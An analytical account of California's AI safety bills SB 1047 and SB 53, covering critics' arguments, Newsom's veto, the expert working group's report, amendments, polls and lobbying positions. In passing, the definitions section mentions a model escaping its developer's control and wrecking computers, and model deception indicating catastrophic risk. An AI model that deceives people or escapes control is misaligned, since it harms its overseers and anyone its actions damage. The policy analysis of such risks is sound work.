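The bill's $100 million threshold counted only the cost of the computing used to train a single model. Andreessen Horowitz argued that the threshold protected nobody because many AI start-ups had raised more than that. But a start-up that had raised $150 million would have had to spend two-thirds of it on one training run before the bill covered it.

The firm also counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations and predicted that the number would at least triple within a year. It had confused the threshold for fine-tuning a covered model with the threshold for training one from scratch, 10^26 operations, which no known model had reached.

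Its claim that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law was also wrong. The bill that the California Legislature passed defined a developer as someone who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one above the thresholds, and the June version's definition was much the same. A start-up that connected a covered model to its own software would have created a derivative without becoming a developer.

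Andreessen Horowitz had a point about fine-tuning. The version of the bill it read set no minimum cost, so smaller companies would have reached the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations as computing became cheaper. The August amendments addressed this by adding a $10 million minimum. They also removed the perjury provision, which the firm had said would force start-ups to hire expensive lawyers.

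Lofgren and Eshoo made nearly the opposite complaint. They wrote that if only a few large companies had to comply, those companies could influence the regulator and entrench themselves. They wanted small firms to have a way to comply safely with the same requirements. It is hard to see how Wiener could have satisfied both them and the investors, since exempting small firms addressed the investors' objection but was the reason for theirs.

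The more general fear was that companies would leave. OpenAI (2024) predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would go elsewhere. In a letter to Wiener published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren expected some companies to incorporate in other states or to withhold models from California, as Meta had just done with one of its models in Europe. Bengio and colleagues replied that the bill covered every developer doing business in California, wherever it was headquartered, and that no large company would abandon the world's fifth-largest economy to avoid safety tests.

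The bill's definition of a developer does not mention California, so moving a company's head office to Texas would not have taken it outside the definition. Andreessen Horowitz noticed the same omission in the version it read, but concluded that a company that trained its models elsewhere might have escaped the law, because courts presume that a state's laws stop at its borders. If the law did reach beyond California, the firm argued, it would burden interstate commerce more than the Constitution allows. A court would have had to settle this, and the bill would have been easier to defend if it had expressly covered only companies that offered their models in California.

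The blogger thezvi looked at share prices for evidence of how the bill would affect AI companies. When Newsom criticized the bill on 17 September, the odds of it becoming law fell from 46% to 20% on the betting site Polymarket. The big technology companies' shares hardly moved that day or on the first trading day after the veto. If investors had expected the bill to slow the whole industry, at least Nvidia's shares should have risen. This is decent evidence against the most pessimistic forecasts for large companies, but we can't infer much from it about start-ups, which have no share price.

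### Open models and other people's misuse

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download, run and change it. The letters usually call such models open source. Small companies rely on them heavily, and Lofgren told Wiener that few or no such models would be released under the bill.

She also objected to the shutdown requirement, or "kill switch". She wrote that nobody would build a product on a model that its developer could turn off at any time. But the requirement did not cover downloaded copies, so it would not have affected a start-up running one on its own machines. A start-up that used the model through the developer's servers could have lost access, but developers can cut off such customers even without such a law.

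Her argument about liability is harder to dismiss. She wrote that the bill would hold the original developer liable when someone else misused its model, and that companies would stop publishing weights in response. She overstated that liability. Ordinary fraud with a downloaded model would not have been a critical harm, and even after a catastrophe, a developer that had taken reasonable care would have had a defence.

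The difficult case is a model that could give real help with a biological weapon. A company can filter requests and ban users while it keeps the model on its own servers, but not once it publishes the weights, and others may then be able to remove the safety training at little cost. SB 1047 required developers to test for this kind of modification and barred them from releasing a model if a derivative posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

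Sunny Gandhi, a vice president of Encode Justice, replied to the members of Congress that the bill protected open developers. In *Setting the Record Straight*, he noted that responsibility passed to anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning. He left out that the fine-tuning also had to use at least 3 × 10^25 operations. More importantly, someone removing a model's safeguards would probably stay far below both thresholds, in which case the original developer would have remained responsible.

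So the bill would probably have stopped some open releases. Supporters can say that a law should stop those releases, and a developer could still have published any model whose risks were reasonable. Lofgren cited a July report in which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, advised against restricting open weights for the time being. That advice concerned the models of 2024, none of which was known to be large enough for the bill to cover. Lofgren and Eshoo also argued that a model blocked in California could be released in another state and reach Californians through the internet. This was a fair point about developers with no ties to California, but most leading developers operate there.

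The two sides also disagreed about whether any of this liability was new. Anthropic thought the bill clarified existing negligence law, while Andreessen Horowitz thought it went well beyond that law. The firm argued that software developers mostly deal with their users under contracts, and that California courts often bar negligence claims for purely economic losses between parties to a contract. But a contract between a developer and a customer does not bind the victims of an attack, and death or physical destruction is more than an economic loss. The firm was right that the Attorney General would gain new powers to sue.

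### Were the risks speculative?

Lofgren complained that the bill was about "hypothetical existential risks" while misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes were already hurting people. In *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, a Chamber of Progress director compared the bill to *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator*.

The bill did not mention human extinction, and damage of $500 million could qualify as a critical harm. But the Assembly privacy committee's June analysis gave the critics some help. It praised the bill as a framework for oversight in the face of possible "human extinction", quoting an open letter by current and former OpenAI employees.

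There was little direct evidence of danger in 2024. Gandhi cited research in which testers had turned GPT-4 into a system with rudimentary hacking skills, and reports of models giving practical help with acquiring biological weapons. Anthropic, which worked with outside specialists in both fields, saw a trend towards serious misuse in perhaps one to three years. Lofgren cited research that had found little evidence of such harm from advanced models. Her claim is compatible with Anthropic's forecast because it was about what models had already done.

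Under SB 1047, even a company with a harmless model would have paid for tests, a yearly audit and lawyers. Bengio and colleagues overlooked these expenses when they argued that companies should not mind being accountable for the risks if the risks really were science fiction. Their stronger argument was that if a state waits until a catastrophe has proved the risk, its law will come too late for the victims.

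The members of Congress also said that the science of testing was immature, which almost everyone accepted. Lofgren told Wiener that the bill would force companies to follow federal guidance that did not yet exist. Gandhi answered that companies would not have to follow it, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had published guidance in July. He was right that the bill only told developers to consider such guidance, but the July document was still a draft. The immaturity of the science weakens the case for audits, but it is less of a reason to let companies skip testing altogether.

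Lofgren also complained that the bill ignored present harms. That was true, but it was a weak objection because the Legislature passed separate bills on deepfakes and election deception in the same session, and Newsom signed several of them.

### Should California have waited for Congress?

This was OpenAI's main objection. The company wrote that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are national security matters, and that federal agencies have the expertise to handle them. It added that policy would be weaker and more fragmented if states competed for the same few specialists. OpenAI supported several bills in Congress and suggested that states work on hiring bias, deepfakes and infrastructure such as data centres.

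In Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener replies that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". This is nearly right, since OpenAI named the safety protocols, the Attorney General and the Board of Frontier Models but objected to a state being in charge of them. It did not identify any duty it could not have carried out, and it said it supported the goal of developing frontier models safely.

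Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that they had defended California's privacy and clean air rules against federal preemption, but that the national interest in this case was large enough for the state to defer to the federal government. To keep people from making weapons with AI's help, they preferred federal controls on the physical tools and materials.

Gandhi replied that a California statute would not prevent Congress from acting, since Congress could override a state law at any time. Wiener replied that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law "since computers used floppy disks". Anthropic agreed in principle that these questions might belong with the federal government, but doubted that Congress would act in time. It suggested that the state draw on federal expertise through guidance from the new US AI Safety Institute.

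Later events have favored Wiener's side of this argument. OpenAI had pointed to President Biden's executive order as proof of federal progress, but President Trump rescinded it five months later. In September 2026 the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law, according to Mission Local (2026), which also reported that Lofgren and Khanna did not regret their opposition. OpenAI's point about expertise still holds. The Attorney General's office could have checked whether a company had followed its protocol, but judging whether a biological weapons test was any good takes specialists, many of whom work for the federal government.

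### The polls

Supporters said the public was with them. Gandhi cited a poll in which 77% of likely California voters favoured the bill, but he did not give the question or name the pollster. He also cited a national figure of 86% for voters who believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, but people could believe that and still oppose SB 1047.

The most useful polls came from the AI Policy Institute, or AIPI, an advocacy group that favours regulation. Critics had accused it of slanting its questions. It therefore wrote a new question together with Dean Ball, an analyst who opposed the bill, and varied the order in which respondents read the arguments. thezvi reports the results, though not the sample sizes:

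| Poll | For | Against | Undecided or no answer | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI's earlier wording: support the bill? | 59% | 20% | 21% | 39 points |
| Wording agreed with Ball: support the bill? | 62% | 25% | 13% | 37 points |
| Same poll: which side's arguments do you agree with more? | 54% | 28% | 18% | 26 points |

The neutral wording barely changed the lead. More people took a side, and slightly more of them opposed the bill. Asking about the arguments instead of the bill cut the lead by 11 points. Majorities of Democrats (68%), independents (58%) and Republicans (53%) supported the bill.

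The 77% in the sponsors' poll is 15 points above AIPI's final figure. Differences in wording, samples or dates could explain the gap. The bill was popular in both polls, though respondents had probably given it little thought beforehand. thezvi, who supported the bill, concedes that voters did not care much about the issue, which may be why a governor could ignore them at little political risk.

### Newsom's stated reasons

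In his veto message of 29 September, Newsom (2024) accepted much of the supporters' case. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. He wrote that companies must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face enforceable consequences. He also rejected two of the opponents' favourite arguments, that there was no problem to solve and that California had no role in matters involving national security. He thought a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did not act.

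His first criticism was that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so a law on large ones could give the public "a false sense of security". This criticism has some merit, since training compute is only a crude measure of danger. The state agency was to update the computing threshold every year, but it could not lower the $100 million minimum to cover cheaper models.

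Even so, this is an odd reason for a veto. A governor who thinks a bill covers too few models can ask its author to cover more, and Wiener complained that Newsom's office had never raised the point while the bill could still be amended. Rules for small models would also have applied to the start-ups and universities that other opponents wanted to protect. On the same day that Newsom faulted the bill for leaving out small models, Pelosi thanked him for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia."

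The criticism applies equally to SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. Like SB 1047, SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it reserves its heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A small company with a dangerous model would escape most of the law's requirements. The worry about false security is arguably stronger for SB 53, because the law relies on documents that the companies write themselves and requires no outside audit.

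Newsom also objected that SB 1047 applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions", regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. This is the joint industry letter's argument that a state should regulate uses and leave development alone.

The bill, however, placed duties on the developers of covered models, not on the functions the models served. A shop that used a covered model to answer customers' emails would have had no duties as a developer. The company that trained the model would have had to test it before release, whatever its customers planned to do with it. Discrimination in hiring depends on the setting, so a rule for employers makes sense. But someone who wants help with a pathogen can ask a general chatbot, and no list of high-risk settings would include that conversation. thezvi and Ball, who disagreed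 about the bill, both warned that rules for every use would burden small businesses far more than rules for a handful of developers. SB 53's duties likewise depend on the model and the developer, not on the use.

Newsom's last objection was that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and he pointed to the work of the US AI Safety Institute and to risk assessments by his own agencies. Wiener called the suggestion that the bill had no empirical basis "patently absurd". Newsom did not specify what evidence would have been enough, but SB 1047 would itself have produced some, since it required developers to test their models and record the results. Of his objections, this one counts least against SB 53, because he announced an expert group on the day of the veto and Wiener amended that bill in July 2025 to reflect the group's report.

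He said nothing specific about audits, the shutdown capability, the duty of reasonable care or open-weight models. Yet SB 53 left out the audits, the shutdown requirement and the duty of care, and kept the compute threshold, which he had criticised at some length.

### What commentators inferred

Few people who followed the bill believed Newsom had vetoed it for being too narrow. thezvi proposed three other explanations: worry about the effect on industry, successful lobbying, and presidential ambitions. The journalist Kelsey Piper blamed lobbyists outright. Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, saw the influence of a wealthy industry that wanted to be left alone. Ball suggested Newsom had timed the announcement for a San Francisco 49ers game so that fewer people would notice. Others speculated that someone in state politics did not want Wiener to have a big win.

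The first explanation has reasonable support. Two weeks before the veto, Newsom publicly worried about a "chilling effect" on the industry, and in his veto message he mentioned the danger of curtailing innovation. Both sides lobbied. Newsom told the Los Angeles Times that the outcome of a bill like this one "depends on who the last person on the call was", though he may have been joking and did not say who that person was.

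Lofgren had written to Wiener in August that she supported rules to "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and the same words appear in Newsom's veto message. Perhaps his staff worked from her letter, or perhaps both offices used a stock phrase. Newsom did not adopt her view that the matter belonged to Congress. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), she praised his decision and repeated that rules should rest on empirical data.

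Commentators offered no direct evidence for the claims about Newsom's presidential ambitions and Wiener's rivals. The argument for these claims is that Newsom's stated reasons fit together badly, which is grounds for doubting them but does not show what his real reason was. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took the veto message at face value and promised to help find a consensus in the next session. CalChamber (2024), the state's main business lobby, thanked Newsom for the veto and offered to work with him on "the safety and transparency of frontier AI models".

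## The expert report and the rewriting of SB 53, October 2024 to September 2025

On 29 September 2024, the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked three scholars to advise the state on governing AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed the bill; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published a draft report on 18 March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. Three weeks later, Wiener used the report to rewrite SB 53, which until then had mostly been a bill to protect whistleblowers.

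### The working group and its task

In line with his veto message, Newsom asked the group for guardrails based on an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models and their risks, as quoted in Senator Scott Wiener's July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists 23 contributors, all at Stanford, Berkeley or Carnegie. None named an AI company as an employer. Another 24 people reviewed the March draft, including Bengio and Lessig, who had both signed the letter supporting SB 1047.

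Between March and June, the group collected comments on the draft and added newer evidence. Some commenters thought outside evaluation of AI models was too immature to rely on, because it lacked standards and evaluators had trouble getting access to the models. The group continued to recommend it. The new evidence came largely from system cards, the documents in which developers publish their test results. In April, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The group concluded that the evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown since its draft, though much of that evidence was what the companies had chosen to publish.

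The expert report contained less about the trajectory of AI capabilities, which Newsom had asked about. It relied on the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by Yoshua Bengio. Contributors to that review disagreed on whether capabilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and there was some evidence for each possibility.

### The case for "trust but verify"

The group argued to Newsom that the state could act without a forecast, and did not give him one. Bommasani and colleagues write that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage, so lawmakers can also use simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other technologies. Acting early may prove unnecessary, but waiting for proof may leave no time to prevent the harm. The group also told lawmakers to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model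 adds to what people could already do with, say, a search engine.

Tobacco is the report's clearest example of an industry that disclosed less than it knew. Researchers had strong evidence in the 1950s that smoking caused lung cancer, and the companies' own studies confirmed it. But in public the companies stressed uncertainty and funded organisations that called for more research. When the government first required a warning on cigarette packets, in 1966, they lobbied to keep it to a single line. Much of what they knew came out only through lawsuits. The four largest companies settled with the states in 1998, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

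If the law had required tobacco companies to publish their internal research, regulators and smokers could have acted on it much sooner. But the group thinks publication would not have been enough, because the companies also distorted evidence that was already public. To argue for outside checks, it cites the oil industry, where ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83% while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Independent assessment could have given policymakers the same information.

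One argument about timing comes from the early internet. Its designers built it for a small community whose members trusted each other. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the connected machines, and it compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. The security flaws remained afterward and became harder to fix as the network grew.

The group derived the principle of "trust but verify" from these cases. Under this principle, the state accepts that developers know their own models best and relies on what they disclose, but makes sure that others can check their claims.

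The comparison with tobacco is limited, and Bommasani and colleagues avoid attributing the same motives to AI companies. Tobacco companies hid a harm they had already established, whereas AI developers openly warn of catastrophic risks whose size they do not know. A duty to publish cannot reveal what a developer has not discovered, which is the group's main reason for wanting outside evaluation.

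Some of the report's examples of successful regulation go beyond disclosure. California's building code limits the height of a stair to 7.5 inches, and the federal government has required seat belts in new cars since 1968. The group reasonably uses both to show that an industry can thrive under regulation. But because both rules require specific safety measures, they support mandatory safeguards at least as well as they support mandatory disclosure.

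### What the group recommended and what it left open

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 developers on what they disclosed in 2024. The averages were 47% for risks, 31% for measures to reduce those risks and 15% for the effects of models in use. The group wanted more disclosure in all three areas, as well as on cybersecurity, testing before release and the sources of training data. It expected the cost to be low because companies already produced much of the information internally. It also advised keeping compulsory disclosures factual, since courts are more likely to uphold factual requirements under the First Amendment.

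The group used "third-party assessment" to mean evaluation by people with no commercial tie to a developer, whom Bommasani and colleagues distinguish from contractors the developer pays. Thousands of independent researchers could look for flaws, but many companies' terms of service prohibit this, so a researcher who does it risks losing access or facing legal action. The group therefore supported a safe harbour, a legal protection for good-faith research like the one cybersecurity testers have.

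The report pointed out a gap in existing whistleblower law. A company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may be doing something dangerous but legal, and a rule that covers only reports of lawbreaking would not protect the employee who reveals it. The group suggested considering wider protection. It left open whether to cover contractors too, which would improve accountability but cost companies more.

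The report recommended combining mandatory incident reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. Aviation and medicine have similar systems, some of which also collect reports of near misses so that the industry can learn from them before something worse happens.

The group agreed with Heim and Koessler that training compute thresholds work best as a first filter, according to a passage quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The group also wanted lawmakers to be able to update the threshold and, if AI development changed, to replace compute with a different measure.

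The report neither endorsed nor opposed any bill. Its eight principles contain no compute figure or penalty and do not mention a duty of care, licensing or a shutdown capability. It also left out AI's effects on jobs and the environmental impact of data centres.

MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) called it surprising how closely the draft report's principles echoed the bill that Newsom had vetoed. The comparison is accurate for published protocols, outside scrutiny, whistleblower protections and incident reports, all of which were in SB 1047. But the expert group did not recommend SB 1047's duty of reasonable care or its ban on unreasonably risky releases, though supporters of both could find arguments for them in the report.

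### SB 53 before and after 9 July 2025

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in February 2025, before the group published its draft. The bill protected AI developers' employees who revealed serious risks, and it revived CalCompute, the plan for a public computing cluster. MultiState described CalCompute as added in July, but Wiener announced that month that the bill "retains" it. The February text did not require developers to publish or report anything, which disappointed some safety advocates. The Senate passed this early version 37 to 0.

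The text of 8 July, which Wiener announced the next day, was a much larger bill. It applied to large developers, which at this stage meant anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or had begun to. They would have to:

- write, implement and publish a safety and security protocol for managing catastrophic risk
- publish a transparency report with the results of their risk assessments whenever they released a new model
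- publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they used in-house
- report critical safety incidents to the Attorney General within 15 days.

The bill required a developer to describe how it assessed and reduced the risk, but did not prescribe any particular test or safeguard. The developer could not make materially false or misleading statements about this. The bill included a civil penalty but left the amount blank. According to MultiState, Wiener summed up on social media the difference from SB 1047 as "No liability". He called the text a working draft.

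The July bill followed the report closely on safety practices, security and testing. It did not include the report's safe harbour for independent researchers or disclosure of how people used the models. Leaving out the safe harbour is more surprising, because the safe harbour would have cost the state little and helped outsiders check the companies' claims.

### The privacy committee's changes

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard the bill on 16 July, after the Assembly Judiciary Committee had approved it 12 to 0. Wiener had agreed to a long list of amendments, which the committee printed in its analysis. Most of them made the bill stricter.

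Developers would have to publish the thresholds at which they considered a model dangerous, and what they would do when a model reached one. Reaching a threshold for the first time would count as a critical safety incident. If a developer found in testing that a new model had crossed its threshold for help with biological weapons, it would have had to tell the Attorney General within 15 days, even if nobody had misused the model.

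The amendments also settled which computing counted towards the 10^26 operations. They included fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to an earlier model.

The committee wanted to spare start-ups, so a company would now count as a large developer only if its revenue had exceeded $100 million in the previous year. Anthropic had recently used the same figure in its own proposal.

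Penalties now depended on what the developer knew and how much danger it had created. An unknowing violation that endangered nobody, such as publishing a document late, carried a fine of at most $10,000, and a first offender could avoid the fine by correcting the mistake within 30 days. The maximum fine was $100,000 for a violation that was either knowing or dangerous. For a violation that was both, it was $1 million the first time and $10 million after that.

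The committee also returned to the shutdown capability, in a much weaker form than SB 1047's. A developer would have had to publish whether it could promptly shut down the copies of a model that it owned and controlled, but the committee stated that the bill did not require it to have that ability.

The committee approved the bill 10 to 0. By early September, Wiener had accepted another round of amendments, this time mostly in the opponents' favour. The table compares the three texts.

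| Provision | 8 July | Committee amendments, 16 July | 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who carries the main duties | Developers above 10^26 operations | The same, with revenue above $100 million | The same, with revenue above $500 million |
| Deaths or serious injuries that make a risk catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Who can change the definition of a covered developer | Attorney General, by regulation | Attorney General, by regulation | Only the Legislature, after yearly advice |
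| Who receives incident reports | Attorney General | Attorney General; within 24 hours, a suitable authority if lives are in danger | Cal OES; the same 24-hour rule |
| Risk assessments of in-house use | Public | Public | Confidential summaries to Cal OES |
| Shutdown capability | Not mentioned | Disclose whether it exists | Not mentioned |
| Third-party audit | None | Every year from 2030 | None |
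| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Highest penalty | Left blank | $10 million | $1 million |

### The September text

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reviewed the new text for a hearing on 11 September. Its *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* explained that the changes were meant to address opposition concerns and called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

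Wiener moved further from the working group's advice when he raised the revenue test to $500 million. The group had cautioned against general thresholds based on a company's size, in a passage that business groups quoted against the bill. It warned that such thresholds could miss small companies with influential models, such as China's DeepSeek, and catch large firms in other industries that were only experimenting with AI. The second problem hardly arises in SB 53, because a company must also exceed the compute threshold, but the revenue test could still miss a company like DeepSeek.

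The September text partly made up for this by creating two levels of duty. Under the July amendments, a developer with less than $100 million in revenue had no duties, however powerful its model. Under the September text, every developer above the compute threshold would have to report critical safety incidents and publish a short transparency report. That report needed only basic facts, such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses. Only large frontier developers would have to publish a frontier AI framework, the new name for the safety and security protocol.

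The definition of a critical safety incident narrowed between July and September. The July version covered any theft of a model's weights, but the September version covered theft only if it resulted in death or bodily injury. Loss of control over a model no longer counted if it only damaged property, so a model that escaped its developer's control and wrecked another company's computers would not qualify unless the damage was catastrophic. Deception by a model counted only if it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The September version also dropped the requirement to report when a model first crossed a danger threshold.

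The narrower definition fits badly with the working group's reasoning, because the state cannot learn much about near misses from a reporting system that collects mainly injuries and disasters. It does spare Cal OES many minor reports, but the July definition was not broad, and the theft of model weights is serious even before anyone uses them.

The September text narrowed whistleblower protection. The July text had covered contractors, freelancers and unpaid advisers who worked on catastrophic risk, but the September text covered only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The committee noted that an outside tester or auditor would have no protection under the bill. An employee who reported a danger rather than a violation of the act also had to have reasonable cause to believe that the danger was "specific and substantial".

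The Attorney General lost the power to update the bill's definitions. Instead, the state's Department of Technology would recommend changes every year from 2027, and the Legislature would decide whether to adopt them. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) describes this as a way for the rules to adapt promptly. That seems optimistic, since each update would need a new bill and the governor's signature. A yearly report is also a rather weak version of the mechanism the working group had requested for adapting thresholds over time.

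In some respects the September text was stricter. The July text required a developer to "write, implement" and publish its protocol. The September text also required it to "comply with" its framework, and breaking its own commitments could now lead to a penalty. The cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million was a smaller concession than it appears, because the $10 million had applied only to a repeated, knowing violation that created a serious danger. The September text also removed the $10,000 limit for minor violations and the 30 days to correct a mistake, leaving a general maximum of $1 million, with the amount depending on severity. Business groups complained that a company could now face that sum for a paperwork error. They were right about the limit, though a court would be unlikely to impose the full amount for such an error.

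SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down. The July version of SB 53 required only a disclosure about that capability, and the September version, a year after SB 1047, removed it from the list of what a framework must contain. Developers still had to explain how they would identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and they could mention a shutdown there.

### The audit requirement from start to finish

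The committee cited the working group's report to justify its audit amendment, but the report only partly supports the amendment. The group called third-party assessment essential and listed auditors among those who might check a company's claims, but it did not recommend a mandatory annual audit. It also distinguished truly independent evaluators from contractors, and an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays resembles a contractor. However, listed companies also pay the accountants who audit them, and few people conclude that financial audits are worthless.

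The 8 July text required a developer only to describe how and to what extent it used third parties to assess its risks. The committee's amendments also required each large developer to retain an independent third-party auditor at least once a year from 1 January 2030. The auditor would report whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its own protocol over the past year and list any parts of the protocol that were too unclear to determine compliance.

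The developer had to give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit and keep the auditor's report for five years. The auditor needed people with expertise in corporate compliance and in the technical safety of foundation models. Within 30 days of finishing, the auditor had to send a high-level summary to the Attorney General, who would use it in a yearly anonymised report. An auditor who broke the rules could be fined up to $10,000.

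This requirement was much milder than SB 1047's, which covered all of a developer's safety duties, including reasonable care. Under SB 53, the auditor compared what the developer did with what it had promised. A company that promised one superficial test a year and ran it could have passed. Vague promises are very hard to break, so the check for unclear passages would have helped somewhat.

The committee chose 2030 because the working group had received complaints in the spring that evaluation was immature. It thought that four years would give an auditing industry time to develop, and that the state should encourage one if companies did not create it themselves. It also wrote that nobody would let students grade their own exams and expect complete honesty.

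By 5 September the audit requirement was gone. In its second analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal first among the concessions and noted that audits had matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation. It recorded no argument against audits. The shortage of qualified auditors was a good reason to start audits late, but the bill already did that. A better argument for removal is that legislators in 2025 could not know whether workable auditing standards would exist by 2030, and they could add the requirement later.

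Removing the audit requirement had no immediate effect on what companies had to do, because no developer would have faced an audit before 2030. But firms thinking of entering the auditing business no longer had a guaranteed market to prepare for. The September text kept only disclosure requirements. A large frontier developer had to describe its approach to using third parties, and summarise in each transparency report how far outside evaluators had been involved.

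### The votes

The Assembly reportedly passed the final text by 45 to 7, and the Senate reportedly agreed to the Assembly's changes by 29 to 8. No senator had voted against the early version, which required very little of developers. SB 1047 had received slightly more votes in favour, 48 in the Assembly and 30 in the Senate, but also more than twice as many votes against in the Assembly.

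## Who supported and opposed SB 53, 2025

Far fewer organisations opposed SB 53 than SB 1047. San Francisco Public Press reports that 165 companies and organisations registered opposition to the 2024 bill. For the hearing on 11 September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed nine opponents of SB 53, four of which would have dropped their opposition in return for further amendments. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions since the text of 5 September. Seven Assembly members voted against SB 53. San Francisco Public Press reports 57 votes in favour, while other reports give 45.

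### The positions on both bills

More than 50 organisations supported SB 53. Its sponsors were Economic Security California Action, Encode Justice (by then usually called Encode) and a new sponsor, the Secure AI Project. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which had sponsored SB 1047, did not sponsor SB 53. The service workers' union SEIU and the California Federation of Labor Unions supported both bills. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA had supported SB 1047 but is not on the list of SB 53's supporters. Anthropic is the only frontier developer on that list.

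No AI developer, start-up or venture firm registered as an opponent of SB 53. In 2024, an Assembly committee had listed Google as opposed to SB 1047 unless amended and Meta as having "concerns", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. San Francisco Public Press found that Google had taken no public position on SB 53. TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* reports that Meta spokesman Jim Cullinan said the company wanted regulation to balance guardrails with innovation. He called SB 53 "a step in that direction" but said it could be better.

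Andreessen Horowitz was more hostile. In *The U.S.’s biggest state by population and economy*, the firm's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, says that SB 53 puts start-ups at a disadvantage and that states should target harmful uses instead. The claim about start-ups is weak, because SB 53 does not cover those that do not train frontier models and places only light duties on the small ones that do. *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53* reports that two other executives at the firm argued that AI bills in California and New York risked violating constitutional limits on regulating interstate commerce.

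| Actor | SB 1047, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Support if amended (July); benefits "likely outweigh" costs, but no request to sign (August) | Support | Its letters |
| OpenAI | Oppose | No formal position found; asked that federal or EU commitments count as compliance | Its letters |
| Meta | "Concerns" | No formal position found; partly favourable comment | Committee list in Transformer; spokesman in TechCrunch |
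| Google | Oppose unless amended | No position found | Committee list in Transformer; San Francisco Public Press |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Oppose | No formal position found; critical comments | Its 2024 letter; McCune's statement |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Oppose | Oppose unless amended | Committee lists |
| TechNet | Oppose | Oppose unless amended | Committee lists |
| Sponsoring groups | Support | Support | Their 2024 press release; committee list |
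| Newsom | Vetoed | Signed | His veto and signing messages |

None of these actors formally declared itself neutral, although Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported* describes most industry executives that way. That fits what they said in public, but some of their trade associations were not neutral. The Chamber of Progress, which opposed the bill outright, has Google, Amazon, Apple and Andreessen Horowitz as members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). Google could therefore stay silent while a group it belonged to lobbied against the bill.

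Some individual critics of SB 1047 changed their minds about this kind of regulation. Dean Ball, who had opposed the 2024 bill and later advised the White House on AI, called SB 53 a "victory for reasonable voices" in the TechCrunch article. Fei-Fei Li, who had also opposed the 2024 bill, welcomed the law in a joint statement with the other two leaders of the governor's working group.

### What OpenAI asked for

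Press accounts of OpenAI's position differ. *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53* mentions an OpenAI letter immediately after reporting that several Silicon Valley companies had opposed the bill. CPO Magazine's *California's Pioneering AI Safety Law Forces Greater Transparency, Establishes Whistleblower Protections* describes the state as "seemingly making peace" with OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had not opposed SB 53 and had only sent comments on harmonising it with other standards.

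Kwon was right that OpenAI did not formally oppose the bill. In 2024 OpenAI had written to Wiener with the word "OPPOSE" in the subject line. On 11 August 2025 its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom instead. In that letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), he did not name SB 53 or ask for a veto, and the committee did not list OpenAI as an opponent.

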